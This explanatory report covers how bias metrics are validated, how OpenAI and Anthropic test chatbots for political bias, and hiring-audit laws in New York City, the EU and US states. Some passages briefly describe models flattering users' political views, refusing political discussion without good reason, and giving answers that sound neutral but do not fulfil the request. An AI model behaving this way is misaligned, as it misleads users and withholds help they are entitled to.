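A metric can follow from a sensible procedure and still be a poor measure. Developers can check it in three ways.

The most direct check is to ask the people affected whether the metric agrees with their judgment. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, who asked people to judge language models' answers on contentious political topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. The agreement between parties makes the result more convincing, since Republicans alone might have been reacting to answers they disliked. But an accurate answer can still seem slanted, so people's perceptions are evidence about a metric but don't settle whether it is right. On other subjects the people affected may disagree, as honest claimants and taxpayers might over how much fraud to tolerate.

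Another check is whether other reasonable choices of metric or data lead to the same conclusion. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how evenly seven language models analysed legally equivalent situations involving different countries. All seven treated countries less evenly in the main comparisons than in control comparisons, even when the researchers left out countries whose statehood is in dispute. The models' ranking, however, depended on the measure. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score in the main comparisons, at 2.87, but Gemma-4-31B had the smallest increase over its control score, at 0.50. The study is therefore good evidence that all seven models have some bias, but weaker evidence about which has the least.

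The hardest check is whether the metric predicts later harm. Developers could record the metric for several versions of a tool, or for several places that use it, and see whether people suffer more where the metric is worse. For the fraud tool, they could compare false positive rates with the number of successful appeals, although this would miss people who cannot afford to appeal. Obermeyer and colleagues did this kind of check when they compared the hospital program's scores with patients' health. Such checks seem to be rare, as only 15 of the articles Putman and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their metric was valid for its purpose.

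### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

The European Convention on Human Rights lists political opinion as a protected characteristic, and AI companies have begun to test their chatbots for political bias. Their choice of metric has commercial consequences. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI had published a test a month earlier that measured different things.

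| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias | Five faults in a single answer | Unequal treatment of two opposing requests |
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four from OpenAI | Six from five companies |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes five questions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

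- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero either. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

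OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would mean that fewer than 1% of political answers were biased. The tests also excluded web search, which affects the sources a user sees.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, criticised OpenAI for not defining its terms and argued that its stated goal of objectivity did not match what it measured. The list of faults supports part of this criticism. Amplifying a user's views is a form of flattery, and a model could flatter liberals and conservatives equally. OpenAI's score would count this as political bias, but a comparison of how the model treats the two sides would show no difference.

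Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' responses to pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A grader judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately recorded how often models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

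The comparison between companies is uncertain because the Claude models ran with their usual standing instructions, which include being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. It limited the test to single responses about American politics and weighted every topic equally.

Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals' models, which invites suspicion of bias, so it repeated some of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgments about even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but two models could make the same mistakes. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved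 a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders were applying different ideas of even-handedness, and a user who wanted the request fulfilled would probably agree with Claude.

An even-handedness score also omits the direction of any bias. At a score of 95%, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs are not even-handed, and these might be split evenly between left and right or all favour one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test that records both the direction and the size of the difference. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) adapts OpenAI's list of faults and uses a majority vote among several graders, which reduces the influence of any one company's model.

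Anthropic still uses its even-handedness test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The share of requests refused fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three newer Claude models scored 99% in October. The site also tested two of them on 36 pairs of its own mirror prompts, using a grader from outside Anthropic, and judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. Scores on Anthropic's test are now so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish well between leading models.

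### Other tests of political bias

A high score on Anthropic's test does not guarantee a high score under other conditions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) used Anthropic's grading rules and found that models' political neutrality changed with the language of the prompt. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers compared each text's position with those of Sweden's parties. Five models were usually near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

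Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test. The Swedish study may have used a later version, but the two results would be compatible even for the same model, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when the user doesn't specify a position.

An American test gave the most extreme results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not simply predicting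 winners.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction not to hedge also removed behaviour that OpenAI trains into its models. Convovo's test therefore measures which way a model leans when it has to choose, while OpenAI's own test measures how well a model avoids choosing. To find out which matters more to voters, researchers would need to know how often people press ChatGPT for a single name and what answer they get.

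## What laws that require each kind of metric have achieved

A law can dictate which metric a company uses. New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools since 2023, long enough for researchers to see how employers respond. The European Union has instead adopted detailed rules for how developers choose and check their data, but has postponed them until at least December 2027.

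### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

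If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 could come from one group and four from the other. The published impact ratio would be 1.0, but the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.25.

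The city sets no minimum ratio. Readers usually apply the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Federal regulators have called it a rule of thumb, not a legal test, and it does not account for the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, although selecting two more women would have closed the gap. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

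Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. But a percentage is a poor way to identify small groups. Two percent of 500 applicants is ten people, too few for a reliable ratio, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 people, which is enough. The exemption mostly affects Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

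The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it does not test whether the people selected or rejected were qualified. For the original hiring tool, an auditor would report the impact ratio of 0.48 but not the gap in true positive rates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that this law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other discrimination laws still apply.

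### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for published audits on the websites of 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the result may not apply to shops or restaurants. The list also included employers already known to have published an audit, which would tend to raise the rate.

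It would be wrong to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. Two employers could use the same tool, and only one of them would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might be in any of these positions:

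- It does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover the way it uses the tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit and is keeping it private.
- It has published the audit where the students did not find it.

The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

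Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. An impact ratio below 0.8 can help an applicant who sues for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost more than the fine, which for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, although this inference relies on the auditors' impressions rather than on measurements.

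### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result of nine low ratios in 386, because the earlier result counts individual ratios, not audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, about half of reports with 30 ratios will include at least one. A single low ratio for a small group is therefore weak evidence of bias.

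Missing data are a bigger problem, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50% of group A and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be from group B. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their group, and all of them were from B. If the tool rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 40/150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio would be 1.2.

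Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that gave the number of people with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contain almost no information about the tool. The rules allow auditors to use invented "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores cannot show how the tool treats anyone. Employers that use the same tool can also pool their real records. An employer can then publish an audit based almost entirely on applicants to other companies, which may have set different thresholds.

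An impact ratio is an outcome metric, but readers needed process facts to interpret it, and most employers had not published them. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a change in the ratios from one year to the next came from a new version of the tool.

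### How the city has enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, got no new resources for enforcement when the law passed, and had received few complaints. The low number of complaints is not reassuring, because applicants seldom know why an employer rejected them and cannot see whether the employer gave a tool's score more weight than anything else.

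In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. It also reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies had published something, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

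Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations, but a department that waits for complaints would have little evidence even if violations were common.

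The department has since become more active in general. Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official, took over in January 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, backed by more money and staff. That may not extend to hiring tools, which Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) does not list among the department's priorities in April. Those priorities include hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and the treatment of delivery workers. The city has passed a law ordering a study of how hiring tools affect employees.

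Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. It led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. Avoiding the tools helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace them are fairer, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

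The European Union's AI Act regulates the process of development much more closely. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring and some medical devices. Developers will have to:

- keep track of where the data came from, why someone originally collected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them
- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
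- assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify any gaps
- examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them
- use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will assess and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

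The duty to state assumptions comes closest to what measurement theory recommends. It would have required the developers of the hospital program to state that they were using medical costs to represent need. The duty to use representative data is easier to reduce to a count of people from each group, and in the experiments on training data, such counts did not reliably predict performance. The act also includes some duties concerning outcomes. Developers must, where appropriate, report how well a system performs for specific groups, but the act does not limit how much performance may differ between them.

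Because EU data protection law normally prevents developers from recording people's race, the act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. They may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and if they meet these conditions:

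- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- They restrict reuse of the data, keep them secure and control who has access.
- They do not let other parties see the data.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- They record why they needed the data.

Article 4a only permits the newly covered organisations to do this, and states that they have no duty to look for bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the exception to stay limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text uses that wording. The conditions protect people's privacy but could make a developer's findings harder to check, because they bar access by other parties, including outside auditors, and nobody can repeat the analysis after the developer deletes the data.

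The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 10.

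The delay was partly because technical standards were late. When the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, it said that both the standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so the standards will largely determine what phrases such as "sufficiently representative" mean in practice.

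These duties do not yet apply, so there is no compliance record to judge. The closest evidence is the poor early response to the EU's requirement for training-data summaries, but companies could not yet be fined for ignoring it.

### Guidance and state laws that combine the two

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends both kinds of metric. It advises organisations to document a system's purpose and context, involve people with varied backgrounds in decisions about risk, and test the system for bias and record the results. The framework is voluntary, so companies can choose which parts to follow, and nobody collects figures on who follows it. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

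Colorado nearly required such a combination. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year. A Republican leader in the state senate said it would have "a chilling effect on attracting tech businesses". Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague to be constitutional, CFO Dive reported. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect.

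The new act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires disclosure and record-keeping but drops the yearly assessments and the duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado will instead apply its existing discrimination laws to automated decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. The original act never took effect, so its repeal is evidence of political opposition but not of whether its duties would have worked.

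An Illinois law in force since January 2026 combines the two approaches in a limited way. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers may not use AI in employment decisions in ways that discriminate against a protected group, even unintentionally. They must also tell employees that they are using AI, and they may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The postcode rule concerns how a tool works, and an inspector could check it by reading the tool's list of features, but a tool could learn much the same thing from an applicant's commuting distance. The state has postponed the detailed rules on notices, and the law does not require employers to measure or publish anything.

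Connecticut has adopted a law that applies from October 2027 and gives employers a reason to test for bias without requiring it, because a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Employers will also have to tell applicants which data a tool uses and where the data came from.

### Changes in federal policy

Some states have extended the law on discriminatory effects, or disparate impact, to AI, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing its own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, arguing that the threat of such cases pushes employers to take race into account. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits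 Shaping Employment Law* that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Mills confuses two states' bills in the article, so the account of the memo needs confirmation.

The president cannot repeal Title VII, and Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But the change weakens an assumption behind Local Law 144, that a bad impact ratio might attract a federal investigation. With less to fear from federal agencies, employers might be more willing to publish bad results, or might feel less pressure to improve them.

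The president's argument is partly persuasive against targets for impact ratios. An employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by raising the scores of everyone from a disadvantaged group, but Title VII prohibits adjusting test scores by race. Correcting the labels, features or training data is safer, but the impact ratio alone does not show which of them needs correcting.

### What each duty makes easy to check and easy to game

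The table compares the three kinds of duty. The first row is based on New York's experience, but the other two are predictions.

| Duty | Easy to check | Hard to check | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish impact ratios (New York City) | Whether the published ratios match the published selection rates | Whether the law covers an employer, and whose data the auditor used | Claim to be exempt, hide bad audits, or rely on pooled or invented data |
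| Document and examine data (EU) | Whether the records exist and, with access, whether they match the data | Whether the developer looked hard for bias | Write vague assumptions, or report a superficial search that found nothing |
| Avoid discriminatory effects (Illinois) | Whether a tool uses a banned feature, if an inspector can see the list | Whether the tool has such an effect, without data on applicants' groups | Avoid collecting the data that would reveal the effect |

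Impact ratios use simple arithmetic, which makes some mistakes easy to spot. By definition, no ratio can be above 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that was, so any reader could see that the auditor had not followed the definition. Mistakes are harder to find in a paragraph about whether data were representative. Under the EU act, most of the documentation will also go to regulators rather than the public.

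People who want duties on outcomes alone argue that the law should specify the result and let companies decide how to achieve it. Process duties impose costs on every developer, including those whose tools already treat groups equally, and a developer can meet every duty and still release a biased tool. The EU conceded part of this when it cited a heavier compliance burden than expected as a reason for amending the AI Act, though it blamed the burden on delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities, not on the duties.

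Supporters of process duties reply that outcome duties act too late, and they can point to the limited guidance and data available to auditors in New York. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits, report problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the law covers. Several of the changes Gerchick and colleagues recommend are process records, including the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data cover.

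The worst problems with New York's law were that employers decided for themselves whether it applied, they published audits only on their own websites, and the department enforcing it waited for complaints. A process duty with the same weaknesses would probably have fared no better, since employers could have exempted themselves from describing their data just as easily as from publishing impact ratios. New York's experience therefore does not show that outcome duties fail in general. *Null Compliance* recommends basing the law's scope on what a tool does, not on how much weight an employer says it gives the result, and requiring employers to submit audits to a public archive. Either change would make a missing audit much easier to interpret.
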